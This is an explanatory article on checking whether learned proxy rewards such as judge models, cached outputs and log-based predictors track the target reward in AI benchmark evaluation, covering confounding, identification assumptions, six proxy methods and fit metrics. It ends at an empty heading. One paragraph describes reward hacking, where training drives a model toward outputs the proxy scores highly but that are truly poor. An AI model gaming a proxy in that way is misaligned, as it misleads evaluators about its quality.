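# Checking whether a learned proxy reward tracks the target reward when AI models are evaluated on benchmarks

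## Target rewards, cheap proxies and the decisions that rest on them

Developers, customers and governments compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers often call the score a reward, a term from reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. In an evaluation, nobody adjusts the model, and the reward is a number attached to an output, usually between 0 and 1, that people report or act on. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that the reward models used in training and the metrics used in evaluation do much the same job, since both take generated text and return a measure of how good it is, although the two research fields seldom cite each other.

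The target reward is the score an evaluator wants to know, such as a reader's judgement of a summary or whether a patch fixes a bug. Measuring it usually takes people and time, so evaluators substitute a proxy reward, which is easier to obtain. This does no harm if the proxy tracks the target closely enough for the decision at hand. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes the usual safeguard as labelling a small sample of outputs and hoping that the correlation between proxy and target holds everywhere else.

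### What the target costs

For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in each occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work against one another, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Votes from the public are easier to collect but are spread thinly across topics. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers, only 0.6% of requests concern the database language SQL. A stable ranking of models on SQL needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates that the site would need around a million votes in total. When the target is ordinary users' satisfaction, the clean way to measure it is to assign models to users at random. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) note in *The Partial Testimony of Logs* that overriding people's choice of model disrupts their work, which keeps such experiments small.

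A trusted label is an expensive measurement that evaluators treat as the target's value for one output, but it is still only a stand-in for the target. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives an example. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's patch counts as a solution. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would merge them. It also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted about 68% of those. The trusted labels therefore disagreed with the projects' own decisions on about a third of the human-written patches. To adjust for this, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a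 raw 34% counts as 50%.

### Three kinds of proxy

The oldest proxies are automatic scores, such as the overlap metrics BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference. They cost almost nothing to run, but a good paraphrase can score badly, and Gehrmann recounts how models trained to maximise them produced clumsy text that scored well. Many evaluators now instead use a judge model, a language model instructed to grade another model's output, often against a list of criteria called a rubric. Jin and Syrgkanis, for instance, use judge scores for a summary's faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) calls automatic grading, often by a language model, increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. Judges can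 look nearly as good as human graders. The automated grader built for *GDPval* agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements follow a pattern. If the judge favours the longer answer in most of them, a model that writes at length has an advantage.

A second kind of proxy is the cached output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. What an evaluator wants to know is the average reward over the answers a model might give. Jin and Syrgkanis write this as q(x, a), for an input x and a model a. A benchmark often stores a single answer for each pair of input and model, and its reward, the cached target, takes the place of the average:

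q_cache(x, a) = r*(x, m_cache(x, a)),

where m_cache(x, a) is the stored answer and r* gives the expected reward of one particular output. The difference can be large enough to matter. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs lay 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help: one agent still scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%.

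The third kind, the baseline predictor, comes from usage logs, the records that a deployed service keeps of its inputs, outputs and user reactions. An evaluator fits a model that predicts the reaction from the output and uses it to score outputs that no user has seen. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. About 82% of users' follow-up messages carried no explicit feedback and only 1% were clearly positive, so the researchers sorted the messages into levels of satisfaction, discarded the ambiguous ones and kept about 186,000 examples. Their predictor did about as well on standard tests as reward models trained on human comparisons collected for the purpose. Another weakness of logs is that users pick the model themselves, so a model's ratings partly reflect who chose it.

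A proxy is learned if someone has fitted it to data. The WildChat predictor is learned in this sense, but BLEU is a fixed formula and a unit test is a fixed program, so they are not. Judge models are an in-between case, because their general abilities come from training but nobody has fitted an off-the-shelf judge to the particular target. A judge becomes part of a learned proxy once an evaluator fits a curve that converts its scores into predictions of the trusted label. Landesberg and Narayan do this with a small labelled sample, in a setting where one trusted label costs sixteen times as much as one judge score. A learned proxy can also use auxiliary features, which are easily computed measurements of an output, such as the size of a patch. The quality of any learned proxy depends on the sample used to fit it.

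### Reporting, ranking and choosing

People use proxies to report a model's level ("this model resolves 60% of issues"), to rank models, and to choose a model for each input separately. A proxy that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another, as the invented numbers below show for two models, A and B, and two inputs.

| | A, input 1 | A, input 2 | B, input 1 | B, input 2 | A, average | B, average |
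|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Proxy P | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Proxy Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Proxy R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

P overstates both levels by 0.10, but it ranks the models correctly and scores the better one higher on each input. Q gets both levels and the ranking right, but anyone who follows it will use A on input 2 and lose 0.2. R scores the better model higher on both inputs but wrongly ranks B above A overall.

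Reporting a level requires the proxy's errors to average to zero for the model in question. The tests in SWE-bench Verified fail this requirement if the target is a patch that maintainers would merge. For models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, METR found that the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the test score, even after correcting for the maintainers' inconsistency. The word "level" is also ambiguous. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST, the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A proxy could measure the first accurately but not the second.

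Ranking models requires less accuracy from the proxy, because an error common to all the models cancels. If model A's true average exceeds model B's by d, the proxy ranks them correctly as long as its error favors B over A by less than d. The best-known evidence that rankings often survive such errors comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used benchmarks, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on one and 11 to 14% on the other, but models that had improved on the old test set also improved on the new one. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks, but he doubts that their stability extends to language models. Some language models have been trained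 on more practice material for a given test than others, and adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can change the order of the top models.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that its automated scores correlate with human scores at 0.54, close to the agreement among human graders, and presents them as suitable for tracking relative progress but not for exact scores. That may well be right, but a correlation across graded answers doesn't show whether the grader treats all models alike, and a ranking depends on that. Landesberg and Narayan describe a failure they consider common, in which a judge model scores configuration A higher because its answers are longer, the company ships A, and users hate it.

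Routing, or choosing a model for each input, saves money by sending easy questions to cheap models, and it can also raise quality. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a predictor, trained on human votes, that estimates a separate ranking of models for every prompt. A router built on it took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. But *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on over 400,000 instances from 33 models and found that several recent ones, including commercial products, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. Routers are also usually evaluated with a proxy. As *RouteJudge* (2026) points out, the usual tests measure whether a router finds the model with the best benchmark score, which may differ from the model users would prefer.

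Researchers often compare a router with an "oracle" that gets credit whenever any model's cached answer is correct. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, shows why this is not a fair ceiling. If ten models each answer a question correctly 10% of the time, a router that must choose one in advance can succeed at most 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent answers is correct is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Using 30 cached answers per question from each of 11 real models, and again treating the models' answers as independent, Chen estimated the gap at 0.4 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems and 5.1 points on a set of hard science questions. The effect can therefore be modest, but with only one cached answer per model, the oracle's score and the estimated ceiling for a router that chooses in advance are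 identical by arithmetic, and no analysis of the cache alone can tell whether a model is good or just got lucky.

### Held-out data and two kinds of error

A linear formula with twenty adjustable coefficients can usually reproduce twenty labels exactly, even if the labels are pure noise. An evaluator therefore splits the labelled outputs into training data and held-out data, fits the proxy on the first and measures its accuracy only on the second. Benchmark designers take the same precaution with the models themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which NIST keeps its test data away from developers so that the questions cannot leak into training.

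Testing on held-out data shows when a proxy has memorised its sample, but not when the same fault runs through all the labels. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and that a predictor fitted to those complaints learns to penalise good refusals. They corrected only 572 such labels. Without the correction, their smaller predictor's accuracy on cases where refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Testing on held-out data from the raw log would not have revealed the problem, because that data contains the same complaints.

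The refusals are an example of systematic error, which pushes scores in the same direction every time. Random error pushes scores in either direction, and averaging repeated runs reduces it. If single runs of a benchmark vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine independent runs varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over many tasks also reduces random error in levels and rankings, but it helps much less with routing, where the choice for one input may depend on one stored answer per model. More data doesn't reduce systematic error, but it does make people more confident in the wrong number. When Landesberg and Narayan computed standard 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 repetitions, none of the intervals contained the true value.

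*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as the true reward minus the proxy, and explains how training pushes a model towards outputs where the proxy is high and the true reward is low. Picking the best of a few finished models puts far less optimization pressure on the proxy, so a proxy that would be dangerous to train on can still be good enough for evaluation. An evaluator therefore needs to work out what evidence would show that the proxy follows the target closely enough for the decision at hand.

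The evaluator first writes down the target, collects trusted labels and lists the candidate proxies, then measures each proxy's fit on held-out data, using a metric that suits the intended use. Jin and Syrgkanis add a step that evaluators often skip. They change the definition of the target while keeping the outputs the same, and look for the point where a proxy stops working. They try this on one benchmark of news summaries and one of code patches. The evaluator must then find out whether the fit holds after a new model or product change, and decide how much to conclude from a passed check.

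## Setting up the check: the target, the trusted labels and the proxies to be tested

Jin and Syrgkanis describe each use of a model with five variables. X is the input, for example a news article to summarise, together with anything else the model receives. A is the model, M is the output and Y is the score, between 0 and 1. U stands for everything about the user that the evaluator can't see, such as a taste for short answers or a habit of rating generously. The target for one input and one model is then

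q(x, a) = E[Y(do(A = a)) | X = x].

E means an average, and the bar restricts it to cases with input x. The notation do(A = a) comes from causal statistics and denotes an intervention that gives everyone model a, whatever they would have chosen. Averaging q over all inputs gives the model's overall value, μ(a). Evaluators need q to choose a model for each input, but μ is enough to rank models or report their overall value.

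### How a log can favour the worse model

Without the "do", the formula would be the average score among people who chose model a, which can be calculated from any usage log. In the invented example below, half the users are generous raters and half are strict. Model B is better by 0.10 for both groups, but most generous users prefer A.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Users choosing A | Users choosing B |
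|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous users | 0.80 | 0.90 | 900 | 100 |
| Strict users | 0.40 | 0.50 | 100 | 900 |
| Average in the log | 0.76 | 0.54 | | |
| Average if everyone used the model | 0.60 | 0.70 | | |

A leads by 0.22 in the log even though B is better for everybody, and a log a thousand times larger would show the same lead. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that a hidden factor influences both the choice of model and the score. If the log recorded who was generous, the evaluator could compare the models within each group, but U is by definition unrecorded. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018) give a medical example in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, where careful patients are more likely to seek treatment and are already healthier, so the treatment looks better than it is. They add that observational data can never prove the absence of hidden confounding.

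The problem remains even if the predictor scores texts without information about which model wrote them. Generous users supplied 90% of the ratings of A's outputs, so a predictor fitted to the log will score text in A's style at about 0.76.

Logs are still attractive because deployed services produce them in bulk. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains a router on logs that record only one model's result for each query, and tries to account for the bias in how users chose models. Jin and Syrgkanis bring in other data instead.

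### Three sources of data

The design combines a usage log (OBS), a randomised sample (EXP) and replay (SIM). The log holds inputs, chosen models, outputs and ratings, and sometimes cheap extra labels. The randomised sample has the same columns except for the extra labels, but the model for each record was chosen at random. It is also much smaller than the log. The experiments use 2,000 or 20,000 log records and 20 to 800 randomised labels, which serve as the trusted labels. Replay means running a candidate model again on a stored input, which produces as many outputs as the evaluator wants but no scores.

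The randomised sample supplies a scoring rule, the average score that users with input x give to output m:

r*(x, m) = E[Y | X = x, M = m, randomised sample].

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under five assumptions, this rule and replay together give the target:

q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn by replaying model a on input x.

Suppose an evaluator replays a model ten times on one article. Seven summaries are of a kind that users score at 0.8, and the other three miss the main point and score 0.3. The estimate of q is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

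This is an identification theorem. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kinds would determine it exactly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a good estimate from 100 labels.

With unlimited randomised data, an evaluator could average the scores for each pair of input and model. Kallus and colleagues make the corresponding point about medical treatments. Jin and Syrgkanis's claim that identification requires both randomised and replayed data is therefore slightly too strong. Replay matters because real samples are small. For example, 48 articles and 20 models make 960 pairs, so 100 randomised labels leave most pairs unrated. The evaluator can instead fit a scoring rule to the labels from all the models, then apply it to replayed outputs that no user has rated.

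### What the five assumptions do

The proof begins with assumptions A1 and A4. A1 is that models in the randomised sample really are assigned at random, so the assigned model is independent of the hidden user state U. It fails if dissatisfied users can switch back to their favourite model and the service records their rating under that model. A4 is that the output doesn't depend on U once the input and the model are fixed. It fails if the chatbot uses memories of earlier conversations that aren't stored as part of the input. Together, A1 and A4 imply that the users who rate a given output in the randomised sample are representative of all users with that input. The scoring rule therefore gives generous and strict users the correct weights, unlike the log.

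A4 also limits the theorem to a single round of interaction. In a longer chat, if X is the opening request and M is the whole conversation, M includes the user's follow-up messages, which depend on the user. Replay can regenerate the model's messages but not the user's.

Li (2026) uses an invented example in *When Both Sides Adapt* to show how this can reverse a ranking. Two models draft emails, and a draft succeeds if it is usable. Both models succeed on 90% of routine requests, but 80% of the new model's routine drafts are excellent, against 10% of the old model's. On difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. Users start with a routine request. Those who receive an excellent draft try something difficult next, those who receive a merely usable one make another routine request, and the rest leave. So 80 of every 100 users bring the new model a difficult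 second request, compared with 10 for the old model. Over the two rounds, the new model's success rate averages 81.1% and the old one's about 86.7%. The old model would therefore score higher in a live experiment, although the new one is at least as good on every type of request.

Li also gives a condition under which replay and a live experiment must rank the two models the same way. The gap between the models on the old model's mix of requests must be at least as large as the change in the mix multiplied by the difference between the new model's best and worst success rates across request types. The second round of the email example fails this condition. The gap is 4.4 percentage points, but the share of difficult requests rises from 11% to 89%, a change of 0.78, and the new model's success rates differ by 20 points, so the gap would have to be at least 15.6 points. The condition is a useful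 screen, but the evaluator has to sort requests into types and know roughly how users will react to the new model.

Assumption A3 is that a user with the same input and hidden state reacts to the same output in the same way inside and outside the experiment. The proof needs this to apply the scores from the randomised sample to a world in which everyone uses model a. As Kallus and colleagues note, an assumption of this kind fails if people react differently because they know they are in a study. A3 also covers the log, but the proof doesn't use that part. If the experiment collects ratings out of five and the log only counts thumbs-up clicks, the log is less useful but the theorem still holds.

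Jin and Syrgkanis's causal diagram includes a related, unnumbered assumption that the model affects the score only through its output. This assumption fails if users score a model differently because they can see its name or because they wait thirty seconds longer for it than for another model. An evaluator can prevent this by hiding the names and equalising the delays.

A2 allows the evaluator to draw M by replay. It requires replay to produce outputs with the same frequencies as the live model, so it fails when a provider updates a model without changing its name, or when a search tool starts returning different documents. A2 also requires every replayed output to be of a kind that the randomised sample covers. If all the rated summaries are shorter than 100 words and a new setting produces summaries of 400 words, the data contain no scores for summaries that long, and a fitted proxy's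 predictions for them are extrapolations. For the same reason, the theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment.

A5 is the assumption that the inputs in the randomised sample come from the population the evaluator cares about. Only the last step of the proof, from q to the overall value μ, uses it. If the experiment recruited volunteers who bring unusually hard tasks, the values for individual inputs would still be correct, but their average would apply to the volunteers' tasks rather than to that population.

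A new model can also change the inputs people give it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with a randomly assigned image generator. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than those using the older DALL-E 2. But when the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3, they got only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from users writing different prompts once they saw what the newer generator could do. An evaluator who had only the old prompts would therefore have underestimated the improvement by about half.

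### What the log is good for

The scoring rule comes from the randomised sample and the outputs come from replay, so the formula for q uses nothing from the log. Bias in the log, however large, therefore doesn't affect the theorem. The log becomes useful because the evaluator has to estimate r* from a small number of labels.

In the example of the generous and strict users, B's true lead is 0.10. With 50 randomised labels per model and scores that have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated lead has a standard error of 0.06, so the two models could easily look tied in the sample. The log has 1,000 ratings per model and a standard error of only 0.013, but its estimate has a bias of 0.32. Expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so the log's precision can't make up for a bias this large. If the bias were 0.03 instead, the log alone would have a lower expected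 squared error than the randomised sample.

Nobody knows the bias in advance, and the methods for building a learned proxy differ mainly in how much they trust the log.

### Six ways to build a learned proxy

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six proxies. In the formulas below, z is an input together with an output, φ(z) is a long list of features computed from the text, and ψ(z) is a short list of auxiliary features. The baseline predictor, f(z), is fitted to the log alone. The evaluator estimates the coefficients w, b, θ and c, with a penalty on large values. The final prediction is always limited to the range from 0 to 1.

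| Learned proxy | Predicted reward | Should do well when |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised-only (EXP-Only) | w·φ(z) + b, fitted to the randomised labels | randomised labels are plentiful |
| Log-only (OBS-Only) | f(z) = w·φ(z) + b, fitted to the log | users' choice of model hardly biases the ratings |
| Representation-based (Representation-EXP) | w·ψ(z) + b, fitted to the randomised labels | the target depends mostly on the auxiliary features |
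| Corrected-log (Grounded) | f(z) − α(θ·B(ψ(z)) + c), with the correction fitted to the randomised labels | the log's error is a simple function of the auxiliary features |
| Pooled (CVCI) | w·φ(z) + b, fitted to both sources with weight λ on the log | the log's bias is small compared with the noise in the randomised sample |
| Pooled-residual (CVCI-Residual) | f(z) + w·ψ(z) + b, fitted to the errors of f in both sources | f captures the hard part of the target and the rest is simple |

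The randomised-only proxy avoids the log's bias, but a hundred labels are too few to estimate its thousands of coefficients accurately. The representation-based proxy replaces the long list of features with perhaps twenty, whose coefficients are much easier to estimate from a hundred labels. The short list may omit something the target depends on, and more labels won't fix that.

The corrected-log proxy comes from Kallus and colleagues. The evaluator fits f to the log, uses it to predict the score of every output in the randomised sample, and records each error, f(z) minus the trusted label. A second regression then predicts the error from the auxiliary features. In the table, B(ψ) is either the features alone or the features and their squares. The evaluator then subtracts α times the predicted error from f(z), where α is between 0 and 1. Kallus and colleagues keep the correction simple because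 it may have to apply to inputs that the experiment did not cover. Their guarantee holds only if the bias has the simple form they assume.

In the invented example, f predicts about 0.76 for A's outputs (0.16 too high) and about 0.54 for B's (0.16 too low). If A's outputs are longer and length is one of the auxiliary features, the correction can remove both errors. If no feature separates the two models' outputs, the errors cancel, so the fitted correction is close to zero and A still scores higher than B. A perfectly estimated correction never makes predictions worse on average, as Jin and Syrgkanis prove, but one estimated from twenty noisy labels can make them worse.

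The pooled proxy comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*. It uses one set of coefficients, chosen to minimise

(1 − λ) × (mean squared error on the randomised sample) + λ × (mean squared error on the log) + penalty.

Setting λ to 0 gives the randomised-only proxy, and setting it to 1 gives the log-only proxy. If the method took a weighted average of the two sources in the invented example, A's estimate would be 0.60 + 0.16λ and B's would be 0.70 − 0.16λ. The ranking would be correct only for λ below about 0.31.

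Yang and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the randomised sample into several parts, such as five, and set one aside. They combine the others with all the observational data, using a trial value of λ, and compare the result with an estimate from the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part and each trial value, then keep the λ with the smallest average squared difference. Badly biased observational data pull the combined estimate away from the randomised one, so the procedure picks a λ near zero.

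In simulations, the method helped only when the bias was small enough relative to the experiment's standard error. When the bias was about 0.8 standard errors, the method cut the mean squared error by 10 to 35% compared with the experiment alone. At 1.2 standard errors it made no difference, and at 2 it increased the mean squared error by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8.

A trial of a job-training programme in the 1970s shows the same pattern. The estimated gain in yearly earnings was $1,794 from the trial alone, while a comparison of the trainees with people from a general survey gave a loss of $15,205. Cross-validation gave the survey comparison zero weight in the combined estimate. After Yang and colleagues adjusted for age, schooling, earlier earnings and other differences, the survey comparison gave a gain of $4. Its average weight rose to 0.8, and the combined estimate fell to $1,282, against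 $1,671 from the trial with the same adjustments. In simulated data modelled on this case, the typical error was $734 for the combined estimate and $647 for the trial alone. Cross-validation is therefore good at rejecting a badly biased data source but can give too much weight to a moderately biased one.

Jin and Syrgkanis hold out all the randomised labels for some of the models, rather than individual labels. They fit the proxy without the held-out labels, then compare each held-out model's average predicted score with its average label. This suits an evaluator who wants to compare models, but the sample must contain enough of them. When it has too few, they hold out individual labels instead.

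The pooled-residual proxy starts from f and pools only its errors. Because the evaluator fitted f to the log, f's errors on the log average close to zero, so a larger λ mostly shrinks the correction. The method suits a log that is broadly right and needs only a small adjustment.

### One stored output for each pair

The theorem requires an average over many replayed outputs, but Jin and Syrgkanis use the cached target instead in their two benchmarks built on real tasks. This substitution matters mainly when the evaluator draws conclusions about which model suits an input. It has little effect on checking how a proxy scores texts, because the proxy and the target both refer to the same stored output.

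Suppose model A fixes a certain bug in 60% of attempts and model B in 50%. With one stored attempt each, there is a 30% chance that only A's attempt works, a 20% chance that only B's does, and a 50% chance of a tie. The cached target therefore ranks the wrong model higher 20% of the time, and a proxy that reproduces the cached target perfectly will make the same errors.

Such cases are common among coding agents. For one agent that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that five attempts would include at least one success on 52.9% of tasks, but would all succeed on only 15.5%. On the roughly 37% of tasks where some attempts would succeed and others fail, the stored result depends on which attempt the evaluator kept. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that, across four tasks, 42% of the tested configurations finished in some runs but not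 in others.

Jin and Syrgkanis repeat their real-task experiments with many random seeds. Each repetition redraws the labels and the data split but reuses the same outputs, so the spread between repetitions does not include variation from generating the outputs. They list generating repeated outputs as future work.

An evaluator who can't produce several outputs for every pair can do so for a subset and use them to calculate the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between the things being tested rather than from differences between repeated runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes it as a standard measure for agents and illustrates the variation between runs with 64 attempts per question. If the correlation for a single run is ρ, the average of k runs has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.5,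 averaging four runs raises the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Splitting and labelling the data

The evaluator should split the data by input, not by row. The summarisation benchmark has 48 articles and 20 summarising systems, giving 960 rows. If a random 80% of the rows went into training, about 16 of the 20 summaries of a typical test article would be in the training set. A flexible proxy could then learn which articles are easy to summarise, and would look accurate without having learned to recognise a good summary. Jin and Syrgkanis assign each article entirely to training or test. This leaves only about ten test articles, and they average over 30 random splits because a single split is too noisy to rely on. Bugs from the same software project also resemble each other, so for code it may be safer to keep whole projects together.

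Labels for testing should be separate from labels for tuning. Tuning the corrected-log proxy requires choosing among two forms of correction, three penalty strengths and several values of α. If the evaluator picks the combination with the highest accuracy on the test labels and reports that accuracy, part of it is luck. Jin and Syrgkanis take their tuning labels out of the randomised budget, so a method that needs tuning has fewer labels left for fitting. This seems the fair way to compare it with a method that needs no tuning. The test labels also shouldn't come from the log, because the log's held-out ratings share its bias.

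Finally, labelling some outputs twice helps measure the noise in the labels. If two people independently score the same outputs, half the average squared difference between their scores estimates the variance of the label noise. Suppose 50 of 500 outputs are labelled twice, which adds 10% to the labelling cost, and the average squared difference is 0.08. The noise variance is then 0.04. If single labels vary across outputs with a variance of 0.10, 40% of that variance is noise, which no proxy can predict. Averaging two labels for every output would reduce the share to 25%.

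The second label should come from a different person, because someone who scores the same summary twice will probably apply the same taste both times, and the noise will look smaller than it is. When the target is the average user's judgement, differences in taste count as noise in a single label, as well as mistakes. Two labels on the same text don't measure how much the model's outputs vary. To measure that as well, the evaluator can generate two outputs for some of the inputs and have two people label each one.

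## Measuring fit: what R², ranking scores and regret each show

After setting aside trusted labels for testing, an evaluator compares them with the proxy's predictions. Different statistics for this comparison can lead to opposite conclusions about the same proxy, so the evaluator should choose a statistic based on the decision at hand. In the formulas below, y is the target's value for an item and ŷ is the proxy's prediction. An item can be a single output or a model's average over many outputs.

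| Statistic | Formula | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out R² | 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of y | checking predictions for individual outputs |
| Rank correlation (Spearman's, without ties) | 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items | ranking many models |
| Pairwise accuracy | pairs in the right order / all pairs | comparing models two at a time |
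| Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | √(Σ(y − ŷ)² / n) | reporting levels |
| Recommendation regret | average over inputs of [highest q(x, a) − q(x, â(x))], where â(x) is the model with the highest proxy score on x | choosing a model for each input |

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the proxy does no better than giving every output the average score. Held-out R² can be negative if the proxy does worse than that. Noise in the labels lowers the highest R² a proxy can reach. If 40% of the variance of single labels is noise, even a perfect proxy only reaches 0.6. Jin and Syrgkanis instead fit a new linear formula from a set of features to the target and measure its R² on held-out data. Their R² therefore measures how well the features predict the target, and a proxy built from the same features with very few labels could do worse.

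RMSE is in the target's units, so for a target scored from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.06 means a typical error of six points out of 100. Jin and Syrgkanis calculate it both over single outputs and over models' averages. The RMSE over averages is the better guide to the accuracy of reported scores, because errors in opposite directions on different inputs cancel when a model's scores are averaged.

### A high R² with the wrong choice every time

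In the invented example below, model A is better than model B by 0.1 on all three inputs.

| | A, input 1 | A, input 2 | A, input 3 | B, input 1 | B, input 2 | B, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Proxy S | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Proxy T | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Proxy S is never off by more than 0.06, but it scores B higher on every input. Choosing the model that Proxy T scores higher always gives the better model, even though T does not capture the differences between inputs.

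| | Proxy S | Proxy T |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| Squared correlation | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| RMSE over outputs | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| RMSE over models' averages | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Rank correlation over outputs | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Pairwise accuracy within inputs | 0% | 100% |
| Regret | 0.10 | 0 |

The target reward varies far more between inputs than between models. Its squared deviations from the average add up to 0.655, of which 0.640 comes from differences between inputs and only 0.015 from differences between the two models on the same input. A proxy can therefore reach an R² of almost 0.98 just by predicting how hard each input is. Splitting the data by input doesn't prevent this, because a proxy can learn general signs of difficulty, such as the length of an article.

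Measuring fit within each input fixes this problem. For each input, the evaluator subtracts the models' average target score from each model's target score, does the same with the proxy scores, and calculates R² on the differences. In the example, the target scores become +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. Proxy S's scores become −0.01 and +0.01, which gives a within-input R² of −0.44 and a correlation of −1. Proxy T's scores become +0.01 and −0.01, which gives an R² of 0.36 and a correlation of 1. T's R² is below 1 because its gap between the models is 0.02 instead of 0.10. This error doesn't change which model scores higher, but it would matter to someone deciding whether A is worth a higher price.

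Even a good within-input fit may not justify routing. A proxy that has learned only that model A is usually better will fit well within inputs, but a router built on it will send every input to A. Comparing the router's regret with that of always using the best single model shows whether the proxy improves on that baseline.

A within-input check requires labels for at least two models on the same input. Paid graders can easily supply these, but an experiment on users often produces only one rating per input. Jin and Syrgkanis's benchmarks have a score for every model on every input, so the check would be possible there. Their published R² figures seem to pool inputs and models, so a high value could partly reflect differences in difficulty between inputs.

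### When ranking scores and regret disagree

Jin and Syrgkanis compared their six proxies in 24 versions of the summarisation benchmark. The versions differed in the size of the log, the number of randomised labels and how strongly users' hidden tastes affected their choice of model. The corrected-log proxy came first in all 24 on two ranking scores, top-1 and top-3, but it had the lowest regret in only 6. The pooled proxy had the lowest regret in 8 and the lowest average regret overall, with the corrected-log proxy second.

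According to Jin and Syrgkanis, ranking scores and regret can disagree because a few large mistakes dominate regret, while ranking scores count every mistake equally. Suppose one proxy finds the best model on nine inputs out of ten and loses 0.50 on the tenth, so its average regret is 0.05. A second proxy finds the best model on only five inputs but loses just 0.02 on each of the others, so its average regret is 0.01. Another possible explanation is that the top-1 and top-3 scores, for which the paper gives no formula, rank the models by overall average, while regret depends on the model chosen for each input.

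The counts also make the disagreement look larger than it is. The lowest regret was never more than 0.0062 below the next lowest, while the corrected-log proxy's regret averaged about 0.032. Each split had only about ten test articles, so some of those wins could easily have gone to another method.

Estimating reward levels accurately doesn't guarantee a good choice of model either. With 20,000 log records and 200 randomised labels, the representation-based proxy had an RMSE of 0.019 for the models' averages, against 0.081 for the randomised-only proxy. Yet the randomised-only proxy had slightly lower regret, at 0.0118 against 0.0124. Errors shared by all the models would produce this pattern, because they cancel in a comparison. A sufficiently small worst-case error does limit regret, but an average error such as RMSE is a poor guide to it.

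Outside a benchmark, an evaluator usually can't calculate regret directly, because each user in a randomised experiment rates only one model. The evaluator can still estimate the average score that the proxy's choices would earn, by averaging the labels from records where the randomly assigned model happens to be the one the proxy would have chosen. With 20 equally likely models, about one record in 20 qualifies, so 800 labels leave only about 40.

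### What a correlation is worth in labels

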